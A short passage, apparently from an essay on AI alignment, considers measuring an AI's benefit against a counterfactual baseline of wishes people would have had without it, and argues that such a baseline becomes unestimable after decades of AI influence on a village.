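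The floor could instead depend on how many wishes of each kind would have been satisfied without the AI. Carroll and colleagues used a similar baseline for recommender systems. Estimating that baseline is plausible for a few weeks of videos, but after an AI has influenced life in a village for fifty years, including who was born there, nobody could say with much confidence what the villagers would otherwise have wanted.
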